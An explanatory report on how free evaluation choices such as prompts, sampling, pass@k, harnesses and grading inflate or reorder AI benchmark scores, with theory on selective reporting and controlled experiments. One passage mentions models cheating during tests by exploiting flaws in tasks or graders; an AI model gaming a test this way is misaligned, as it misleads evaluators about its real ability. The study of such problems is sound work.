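# How free design choices skew AI evaluation results, and how to compare models fairly

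## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that read a text and continue it piece by piece. Some benchmarks resemble written exams. Others test agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools, for instance to fix a bug in a program. When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table of scores for the new model, its predecessor and a few competitors. A score is first-party if the model's own developer publishes it, and third-party if anyone else does.

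Each number in such a table depends on both the model and the configuration, the full set of choices under which someone tested it. The benchmark settles some of these choices and leaves the rest, called free choices, to whoever runs the test. Parupudi (2026) points out in *There Is No Neutral Harness* that even a plain multiple-choice exam, which fixes the questions and the correct answers, leaves open the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the way of reading off the model's answer. In a like-for-like comparison, every choice that affects the score is the same for each model, or differs in a stated and justified way. Two scores on the same benchmark may fall well short of this standard.

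Many people act on benchmark scores. The scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy, according to *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. High scores help companies win customers and recruit engineers, and confusion over them makes it hard for customers and investors to tell which model is best at what, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, so regulators also see test results. Developers also use benchmarks to decide how to release a model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes hacking tests that the company ran to find the limits of the model's abilities, as well as the stronger safeguards it added.

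### From one question to a published number

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. It is among the simplest current benchmarks, so it makes a good example.

An evaluator first chooses whether to run the whole benchmark or only a subset of its tasks, and which version to use, since many benchmarks have more than one. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent solves tasks by typing commands into a computer, adjusted the time, processors and memory for its tasks, repaired some tasks, and dropped others that had become too easy to separate models. A subset can also arise by accident. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

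Next comes the prompt, the text that the model receives. GPQA supplies the question and the four answers, but somebody has to write the instructions around them. There may also be a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. Most evaluators leave this to an evaluation package, a software library that runs many benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how four public code libraries present the same GPQA question:

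| Library | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer and invites step-by-step thinking | None | 0 for models reached over the internet |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line in a set format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for a letter | None | 1.0 |
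| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line in the same set format as simple-evals | A one-line greeting to a "helpful assistant" | 0.5 |

Evaluators can add worked examples, which are other questions shown with their correct answers. They can also ask the model to reason before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In the 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan complained that companies often varied both practices from one model to the next when they reported scores.

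The last column of the table is a sampling setting. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token; at higher temperatures, it picks unlikely ones more often. Two other settings, top_p and top_k, exclude the least likely tokens. Recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. An evaluator can test at one effort level, or test at all of them and keep the best result. OpenAI notes beneath its launch tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort".

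Because sampling is random, a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Evaluators therefore often run each question several times and combine the results in one of four ways. Averaging over all attempts gives pass@1, the chance of success on a single try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users need the same good result every time. In a majority vote, written cons@k or maj@k, the evaluator samples k answers to a question and scores only the most common one. All four results are percentages, so readers can't tell them apart in a table that omits the label.

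Terminal-Bench tasks, unlike GPQA questions, require tools, which the model gets through a harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test. It sets the model's tools, its memory and how its context (the text the model can see at any moment) is managed. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, details the firm's harness for one office-work benchmark. The agent gets a tool that runs code, another for viewing images if the model accepts them, and two for submitting its work or giving up. It has no internet access and at most 500 turns. Changing any of this may change which tasks the same model solves, so, as Anthropic puts it, an agent's score is a score for the harness and the model together. The word "harness" also has looser uses. Parupudi applies it to the prompt format and scoring method of a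 multiple-choice test, and lm-evaluation-harness is an evaluation package.

Limits on tokens and time matter because a model that runs out of either usually leaves no answer to score. Artificial Analysis allows models without a reasoning mode 16,384 output tokens per answer, and allows reasoning models the maximum their developers state. The computing environment can also end a run early. Anthropic describes a Terminal-Bench task on which some models begin by installing a large set of statistics libraries. This works if the machine has plenty of memory, but if it has little, the run is shut down before the agent starts writing its solution. A model that does the mathematics with basic tools can still finish. Evaluators of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also have to choose a company to host the model, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens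 than they advertised.

The model's answer then has to be graded. For GPQA, a short program usually searches the text for the chosen letter, and a program written for one format can miss a correct answer in another. Another method skips the written answer and takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability. For open-ended work, the grader is often a second AI model, and evaluators choose that model and its instructions. Artificial Analysis grades its office-work benchmark with a panel of three models from different developers, to reduce the bias of a grader towards models from its own family.

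Some runs produce nothing to mark, because the connection fails or the model refuses. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call up to 30 times, reviews by hand whatever still fails, and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted. In an experiment on hosting companies, Epoch AI deliberately counted a question as wrong after three failed retries. Refusals are harder to handle. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safety filters kept some test prompts from reaching that model, and that a weaker model answered them or they went unanswered. An evaluator can then accept the weaker model's answer, mark the question as failed, or leave it out, and each option measures something slightly different.

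The evaluator then averages the marks into a score. The score has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. For a model that gets 80 percent on 198 questions asked once each, the standard error is nearly three percentage points. Somebody then decides what to publish, including which benchmarks, which rival models and which versions of those models. Forlini reports that companies usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests themselves. The numbers in one row of a launch table can therefore come from several configurations.

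### Gaming, honest variation and tuning

Gaming means choosing settings because they raise the reported score and not disclosing the choice. A developer who picks a flattering setting and discloses it isn't gaming, because readers can take it into account, though the comparison may still be unfair. A developer who picks a setting for convenience and forgets to mention it is being careless rather than gaming.

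Benchmark scores can vary without any dishonesty because competent people make different defensible choices. Parupudi tested 12 models under 26 configurations of the kind used in published work, none of them designed to make a model fail, and the scores of single models still moved by tens of percentage points. A surprising score is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

Tuning is legitimate too, within limits. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show what it can do, and with too little of it, a model will fail at tasks it is capable of doing. The best available harness is the right choice for finding out the most that current systems can achieve. For ranking models, Epoch AI considers one standard harness usually better, because fitting the harness to each model encourages tuning to the test itself and makes direct comparison difficult. I think the acceptable amount of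 tuning depends on the claim. A developer can support "this system reached 90 percent" with heavy tuning if it describes that tuning, but "our model beats theirs" requires comparable effort on both models.

Data contamination and cheating also inflate scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) defines contamination as a model having seen the benchmark's contents during training. The model can then recite answers from memory. A model can also cheat during the test by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) documents cases in which such shortcuts earned most of the credit.

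Gaming is hard to tell from honest variation, because the difference lies partly in motive. After OpenAI changed several published figures around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", which Forlini explains as re-running evaluations under different conditions to maximise the score. OpenAI replied that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, and that its changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of the available model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model version, the harness and the grading are typically all still shifting in the last days before a launch. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations. Even *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a sharp critique of the industry, grants that widespread intentional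 misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

Outsiders can check only the disclosure half of the definition, and disclosure is poor even in research papers, which have room to describe methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined academic evaluations of AI models and found that 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.18 percent, disclosed every part of the configuration that applied to them. About 72 percent described their prompting strategy, but fewer than 6 percent covered tool use. Most of these researchers had no model to sell, so an undisclosed setting is not by itself evidence of gaming.

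### A catalogue of questionable practices

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than forty practices that undermine a reported result but stop short of outright fraud. Some, such as contamination, are faults outside the configuration. Those that exploit free choices help the developer's own model, handicap its rivals, or hide runs.

The most familiar way to skew a result is to favour one's own model. The developer tries several prompts, harnesses, effort levels or task subsets and chooses the one that gives the model its best score. This practice is older than language models. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes researchers who search for a data set on which their new method wins, or for a way of preparing the data that favours it.

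A developer can also widen the gap by putting rival models at a disadvantage. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes the standard method, which is to search systematically for the best settings for one's own model and leave the others on their defaults. Choosing weak rivals or outdated versions also works. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns about the choice of competitors and about re-scoring them oneself, since the person configuring the rival's test hopes it will lose. Copying the rival's published score avoids that conflict of interest, but the score then depends on a configuration somebody else chose. Neither practice proves bad intent. Chan notes that outsiders often struggle to pick the right version of a competitor's model because companies update their models with little notice.

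Hidden runs are a form of selective reporting, which means running several configurations or tests and publishing only the favourable results. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades of debate about evaluation and identified 22 recurring concerns, one of which is that a score alone conceals how much effort went into reaching it. Developers can also select which benchmarks to report. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2 percent of the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 launches appeared in only one developer's announcements. This shows how little the announcements overlap, but not how many unfavourable results the developers left out, because the count covers only published results.

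The effects of these practices compound. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a study of software for solving physics equations, distinguishes the effect of weak competitors, which make the published wins too large, from that of selective reporting, which removes the losses. The two problems also need different remedies. A reader who has the full configuration for every model in a table can spot a favoured model or a handicapped rival. Hidden runs are harder to catch, because a developer can describe the published run completely and truthfully without mentioning the others.

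## Theory: how choosing among settings raises a score

Psychologists ran into this problem before AI developers did. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) studied the decisions that researchers make while analysing an experiment, such as when to stop collecting data and which observations to exclude, and called them researcher degrees of freedom. To show how much damage undisclosed choices can do, the paper presented evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another song, and according to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger. The students were real, the statistical methods were legitimate, and the result was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less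 than 5 percent of the time.

Simmons and colleagues then simulated common research practices on random data that contained no real effect. A researcher who sticks to one test will find a "significant" effect in 5 percent of such data sets. When the researcher could choose among two outcome measures and their average, the rate rose to 9.5 percent. Combining four kinds of flexibility raised it to 60.7 percent.

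### Forking paths

Researchers can do this without bad intent. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about the right choice and the wish for a significant result. In about 30 psychology articles, they found many different rules for excluding responses as "too fast", with cut-offs that included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Every rule was defensible, so a researcher could sincerely settle on whichever one gave the hoped-for answer.

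Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can go wrong even with a single analysis. They distinguish "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best, from a more innocent procedure in which someone runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the idea that men are more ideological, while an effect only among women would fit the idea that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test, chosen after seeing the data, but would also have counted several other patterns as a success. Researchers tend to reply to this criticism, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, but their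 choice of analysis still depended on the data.

The same thing can happen in benchmark testing. Suppose a team expects its new model to score 70 percent and it scores 64. The engineers investigate, find that the grading program missed some correct answers, fix it, and publish 69. The fix is correct, but if the model had first scored 75, nobody would have investigated, and any fault that raised the score would have remained. Such repairs therefore raise scores on average, even though the team never searched for a flattering configuration. Leech and colleagues, who apply the idea of researcher degrees of freedom to machine learning in their catalogue of questionable practices, classify choosing the best prompt afterwards as plausibly accidental, but not choosing the best evaluation code afterwards. The example suggests that a choice of evaluation code can be innocent too.

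Gelman and Loken also say that forking paths matter little when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. If one model leads another by 20 points, it will usually remain ahead under any reasonable choice of settings, but a model that leads by two points may not.

### The best of k configurations

Because a benchmark produces a number, rather than the yes or no that a psychology experiment typically produces, the useful quantity is how far the best result lies above the average.

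Suppose a developer tests one model under k configurations, and the results are independent draws from the same normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the typical distance of a result from the mean. The best result is below a given value only if all k results are. If each result has probability F of falling below that value, the best of k has probability F^k. This gives the distribution of the best result, and its mean is the expected best result.

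For k = 2, the larger result equals the average of the two results plus half the gap between them. The expected value of that average is the mean, so the expected gain is half the expected gap. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about 1.13σ, and the expected gain is about 0.56σ. For larger k, numerical calculation gives an expected gain of 1.16σ for five configurations and 1.54σ for ten.

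Suppose two equally good models would both average 70 percent across all reasonable configurations, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Developer A tries ten configurations and reports the best score, so its expected score is 70 + 1.54 × 2, or about 73.1. Developer B tries only one, so its expected score is 70. On average, A appears to lead by about 3.1 points. A will come out ahead ten times out of eleven, because B's single result has a one in eleven chance of being the highest of the eleven.

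The gain grows slowly as k increases. With a hundred configurations it is about 2.5 standard deviations, a little over twice the gain from five. Leech and colleagues cite an extreme case in which keeping the best of 10,000 random starting points for training produced a spurious gain of 1.82 percent on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A developer gets much of the available benefit from the first few tries, so even casual searching is a concern.

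The assumption of independence exaggerates the gain, however. All of A's configurations use the same model and usually the same questions, so an unusually easy set of questions lifts every result together. We can split each result into a part that all the configurations share and a part of its own. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, the separate parts have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). Choosing the best configuration can exploit only these separate parts, so the expected gain shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). With a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gains are:

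| Configurations tried | Gain in standard deviations, if independent | Points gained, if independent | Points gained, correlation 0.5 | Points gained, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves A with an undeserved lead of 1.4 points after ten tries.

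Trying the same number of configurations for each model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose models A and B are equally good on average, but their scores across configurations have standard deviations of 4 and 2 points. If each developer reports the best of ten independent configurations, the expected gain is about 6.2 points for A and 3.1 for B, so A comes out ahead only because it is more sensitive to its settings.

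### Luck and real setting effects

A configuration may score highest because of luck or because it suits the model. These two causes have different consequences, so it helps to separate them.

Suppose that real differences between settings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that random noise, for instance from sampling the model's answers, has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so together they produce the spread of 2 points in the example (1.6² + 1.2² = 2²). On average, each contributes to the winner's margin in proportion to its variance, so about 2.0 of A's 3.1 points come from the setting and 1.1 from noise. If someone runs the winning configuration again, its expected score is 72.0 rather than 73.1.

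Statisticians call the loss of those 1.1 points the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The other 2.0 points are a real gain that will show up on every re-run. But the gain depends on both the model and the setup, so a customer who uses a different prompt or harness may not get it. B's model might also have gained as much if B had searched for better settings, and the ranking of two models can reverse when the configuration changes.

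*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much of the gain is due to luck in automated systems that repeatedly generate candidates, score them on a set of questions and keep the winners. After 19 generations, the gain on the questions used for selection exceeded the gain on 300 held-out questions by 10.8 points when the selection set had 16 questions, 6.1 points when it had 64 and 1.8 points when it had 256. Shrinking each winner's measured advantage by a calculated factor removed most of this bias on average. With 16 questions, though, the corrected figures for particular experimental settings could still be as much as 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied a correction to leaderboard scores, which also reduced the inflation, but near-tied models remained hard to rank.

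There is also evidence that selection on luck can be harmless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examines more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. Contestants could check their entries repeatedly against a public ranking, but the final ranking came from a separate test set that was used only once. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning entries that did well only on the data behind the public ranking. The formula predicts this result if noise was small compared with the real differences between entries.

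Collecting more data reduces noise but doesn't remove the effect of settings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers and the votes produce a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. He applied the best-of-k formula to a developer who enters 27 variants and reports only the top one, and compared three ways of judging the answers:

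| Who judges the answers | Expected gain in the data (median of 163 matches per model) | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo points | 10 |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

Individual voters' quirks average out as votes accumulate. But the quirks of a single AI judge and its prompt affect every match in the same way, so most of the gain from choosing among settings remains.

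### Averages, pass@k and majority votes

How evaluators combine repeated attempts at a question can change the score far more than their choice of prompt. Let p be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly on one attempt.

Averaging over k attempts makes the measured score more precise but leaves its expected value at p. For a question with p = 0.3, the standard error falls from 0.46 with one attempt to 0.23 with four. More attempts don't reduce the uncertainty from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, so an error margin based only on re-runs is too narrow for a claim about the model's general ability.

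Pass@k does raise the expected score. A model fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7^4, or 0.76. The model hasn't improved, but a reader who mistakes pass@4 for pass@1 will think it answers 76% of such questions correctly instead of 30%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attacks on a model's safeguards, where the attacker needs only one success.

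The formula works for a single question, but it can't convert a whole benchmark's pass@1 into pass@k. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 30 percent if one has a 0.3 chance of solving each question and the other always solves 30 percent of the questions and never solves the rest. At pass@4, the first model scores 76 percent and the second still scores 30 percent.

In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this is biased. The error is towards scores that are too low, because the formula's curve bends downwards: an overestimate of p adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the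 c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed and k = 4, there are 210 possible groups, of which 35 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 0.83. This is higher than 0.76 because 3 out of 10 is just one possible outcome for a model with p = 0.3. Over many samples, the estimates average out at 0.76. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. It criticises the practice of using the number of test cases for a single program as n, since those aren't separate attempts.

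Chen and colleagues' results show how much a score depends on the way attempts are combined. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7 percent of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. It scored 44.5 percent when it made 100 attempts per problem and submitted the one to which it assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5 percent when a problem counted as solved if any of the 100 attempts passed the tests. The paper notes that this last measure, pass@k, is equivalent to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can choose among attempts in roughly this way, but someone who asks a medical question can't.

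The choice of k also affects which other settings score best. For one of the smaller models in the paper, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature gives more varied attempts, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 attempts has to succeed. Two models tested at the same temperature may therefore both score far below their best.

A majority vote needs no oracle, but it amplifies the model's most likely answer, so it can lower a score as well as raise it. On a question with two possible answers, a vote of five is correct if at least three attempts are correct. With p = 0.6, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct attempts are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. With p = 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32.

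The same logic applies to questions with more than two possible answers, except that the correct answer only has to be the model's most common one. If a model picks the right option 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong options 20 percent of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But a large vote will almost always be wrong if the model picks one particular wrong option 50 percent of the time.

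The effect of voting on a whole benchmark thus depends on the mix of questions. Consider a model that always gets half of a set of two-answer questions right and has p = 0.4 on the other half. Its average score is 70 percent, and a majority vote over five answers lowers it to about 66 percent. A developer who tries both scoring methods and reports the higher result is again reporting the best of k results, with k = 2.

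### Why developers may not disclose their choices

In the example of two equally good models, each developer has an even chance of coming out ahead if both report a single configuration. If only developer A reports the best of ten, A's chance rises to 91 percent. If both do, the chances are even again, but both scores are about 3 points too high. Reporting the best of ten is therefore the better strategy for each developer whatever the other does, as long as readers take the scores at face value.

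If readers knew how many configurations A had tried, they could subtract the expected gain. The corrected score would be more precise than a single result, because the best of ten normally distributed results varies only about 0.59 times as much as a single one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves a more general result: when the noise is normally distributed, the highest results from a larger sample are more informative to a decision-maker than the same number of random results. For other distributions they can be less informative. A 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues specifies that the audience must anticipate the selection. Averaging all ten results would be better still, but much of the harm from picking the best comes from the audience not knowing about it.

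Why, then, don't honest developers publish their number of tries and shame the others into doing the same? Economists have a well-known argument that they should. The developer that searched least gains by disclosing this, because its score is the most trustworthy. Readers then assume that the silent developers searched more, which gives the one that searched least among them a reason to disclose too, and so on until readers assume the worst of any developer that stays silent. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for this process, called unravelling: the sender (here, the developer) always has the information and the audience knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. Outsiders must also be able to verify what the sender discloses.

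Benchmark reporting meets these conditions poorly. The biggest obstacle is verification, since outsiders can't see hidden runs. Disclosure can also harm the sender, for instance by revealing a valuable harness to rivals. But a small loss isn't enough to stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can persist as long as the loss never exceeds what the sender gains by disclosing rather than letting the audience assume the worst.

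Readers may also fail to infer that an unreported result is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the recipients weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a model like that of Di Tillio and colleagues in the laboratory. Participants acting as researchers behaved as the theory predicts and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but those acting as evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

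Competition also affects what developers work on. In *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) define benchmark hacking as tuning a model to score highly without improving how well it generalises or faithfully solving the intended problem. Their revised version, *Performance Manipulation* (2026), applies the same theoretical model to job applicants as well. Each contestant has a level of ability that only they know, and divides their effort between two activities. Creative effort, such as devising a new method, is more productive for abler contestants. Mechanistic effort, such as trying out many settings by brute force, is equally productive for everyone and becomes more so as AI improves. Both raise the expected score, with diminishing returns. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score, which depends partly on luck. Contestants receive a prize for their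 rank plus a benefit that grows with the score itself, but their total effort counts against these gains.

Qiu and colleagues prove that this contest has an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy) where more able contestants have expected scores at least as high as those of less able ones. When AI tools are weak, more able contestants have strictly higher expected scores. Once the tools are strong enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort alone and the scores no longer carry information about ability.

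In the model, a contestant is hacking if they put in more mechanistic effort than they would without a prize, but no more creative effort. The least able contestants do this, while more able ones also increase their creative effort. Bigger differences in prizes between ranks reduce the number of contestants who hack.

Data from 28 Kaggle competitions held between 2010 and 2021 are consistent with part of this theory. Qiu and colleagues had a language model classify the techniques in about 1,500 contestants' programs, and found that experts used a larger number of creative techniques than other contestants but about as many mechanistic ones. All the data come from contests, so they can't show how the same people would have worked without a prize.

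The paper gives the race between language-model developers as an example of such a contest, but its theoretical model covers only part of that race. In the model, every contestant's result counts, so nobody can run ten configurations and publish only one. Bigger rewards for first place reduce hacking in the model because they draw out more creative effort. This finding is risky to apply where developers can also select which results to publish, because bigger rewards make that selection more profitable too.

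Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, include selective reporting in a computer simulation of developers, customers, funders and regulators. Each simulated developer publishes its highest measurement so far, so its score can never fall. Over 40 rounds, this rule alone would raise a model's score by about 2.2 standard errors even if the model never improved. Scores and customer satisfaction diverge when benchmarks reward different abilities from those customers need and developers learn that working towards the benchmark raises scores faster. No simulated company has to intend to mislead anyone. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it doesn't show how often real developers behave this way.

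*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of such behaviour in real scores and found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting. It placed models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability, then compared capability estimates from benchmarks it classed as targets of optimisation with estimates from the others. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the targeted benchmarks. The method can detect only a difference between the two groups, so it would miss developers who picked flattering settings on every benchmark alike.

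## Controlled experiments on question-and-answer tests

A developer can gain more by choosing among configurations when scores vary more between them. Researchers measure this variation by keeping the model fixed and either changing one choice at a time or running every combination of several choices.

### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

The best-known case is from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones involved. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how users of the company's public ranking noticed that Meta's open model LLaMA had a far lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

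Hugging Face ran several models through three programs for MMLU. Their prompts were nearly identical, but they read off the answer differently. The original program, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's package HELM took the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary, so anything other than the correct letter counted as wrong. The version of lm-evaluation-harness then in use compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together. The scores, in percent, were:

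| Model | Original program | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

lm-evaluation-harness scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower than the original program did but GPT-NeoX-20B 7 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. It also moved Falcon-40B from third place in this group to first. Volunteers later changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original program. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate ranking with standardised prompts and published all raw prompts and predictions.

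Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that formatting details such as capital letters, spaces or separators can change the scores of open models considerably. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues argued that results from a single prompt format can misrepresent a model's quality. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the order of the options or the method of selecting an answer on MMLU and similar tests moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

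### Three models and 48 configurations

Someone choosing between two models mainly wants to know which is better. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often that verdict reverses. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models are small compared with the largest open models, which have a trillion parameters or more. The five benchmarks all test alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as people want it to.

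Each configuration combined one of four prompts, one of two scoring methods, and zero, three or five worked examples. Free-form scoring uses the model's written answer, so those configurations also varied across three sampling settings. Probability scoring compares the probabilities of fixed options, which sampling doesn't affect. Four of the benchmarks each had 36 free-form and 12 probability configurations. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, permits only probability scoring, so it had 12. Within each benchmark, every configuration used the same roughly 295 questions.

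For two models A and B, let N+ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N− the number in which B scores higher, and |C| the total number of configurations. The rank-flip rate is

min(N+, N−) / |C|.

Suppose A wins in 30 of 48 configurations, B wins in 16, and they tie in 2. The majority verdict is reversed in 16 of the 48 configurations, so the rate is 0.33. An evaluator who wants B to win can pick any of those 16. The rate is 0 when the verdict never reverses, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each model wins in half the configurations.

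Li and colleagues calculated the rate for each pair of models. The table gives the highest rate for any pair, and the number of different orders in which the three models finished, out of a possible six:

| Benchmark | What it tests | All configurations | Free-form only | Probability only | Orders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 4 |
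| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.25 | n/a | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models just by changing the configuration. One ranking required sampling at temperature 0.7, which is not a standard setting for these benchmarks, but the other five did not.

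Part of this instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure slightly different things. On TruthfulQA, all 12 probability configurations ranked the models in the same order, and the rate was lower within free-form scoring than with both methods combined. Mixing the methods doesn't explain the results on ToxiGen and XSTest, where the rate was at least as high within free-form scoring alone.

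The rate also gives a one-question lead the same weight as a fifty-question lead, so models of similar ability will produce many reversals. On ToxiGen, differences between the models explained only 1.8 percent of the variance in free-form scores. But individual models' scores also varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B scored from 14 to 69 percent on TruthfulQA, and changing only the scoring method could move its score by 47 points.

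Coding mistakes can have effects just as large. A review of the study's code found eight errors. The worst cut off the end of long prompts, so the model received the worked examples but not the question. Correcting the errors changed individual scores by up to 51 points.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three evaluation packages with the same stated settings, including temperature 0, no worked examples and 300 questions:

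| Package | What it scored on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA (%) | BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | The probabilities of the complete answers | 46.0 | Not available |
| HELM | The probabilities of the candidates, after joining question and answers into one text | 61.7 | 91.0 |
| Inspect | The probabilities of the letters A to D, with the answers listed in the prompt | 67.7 | 68.3 |

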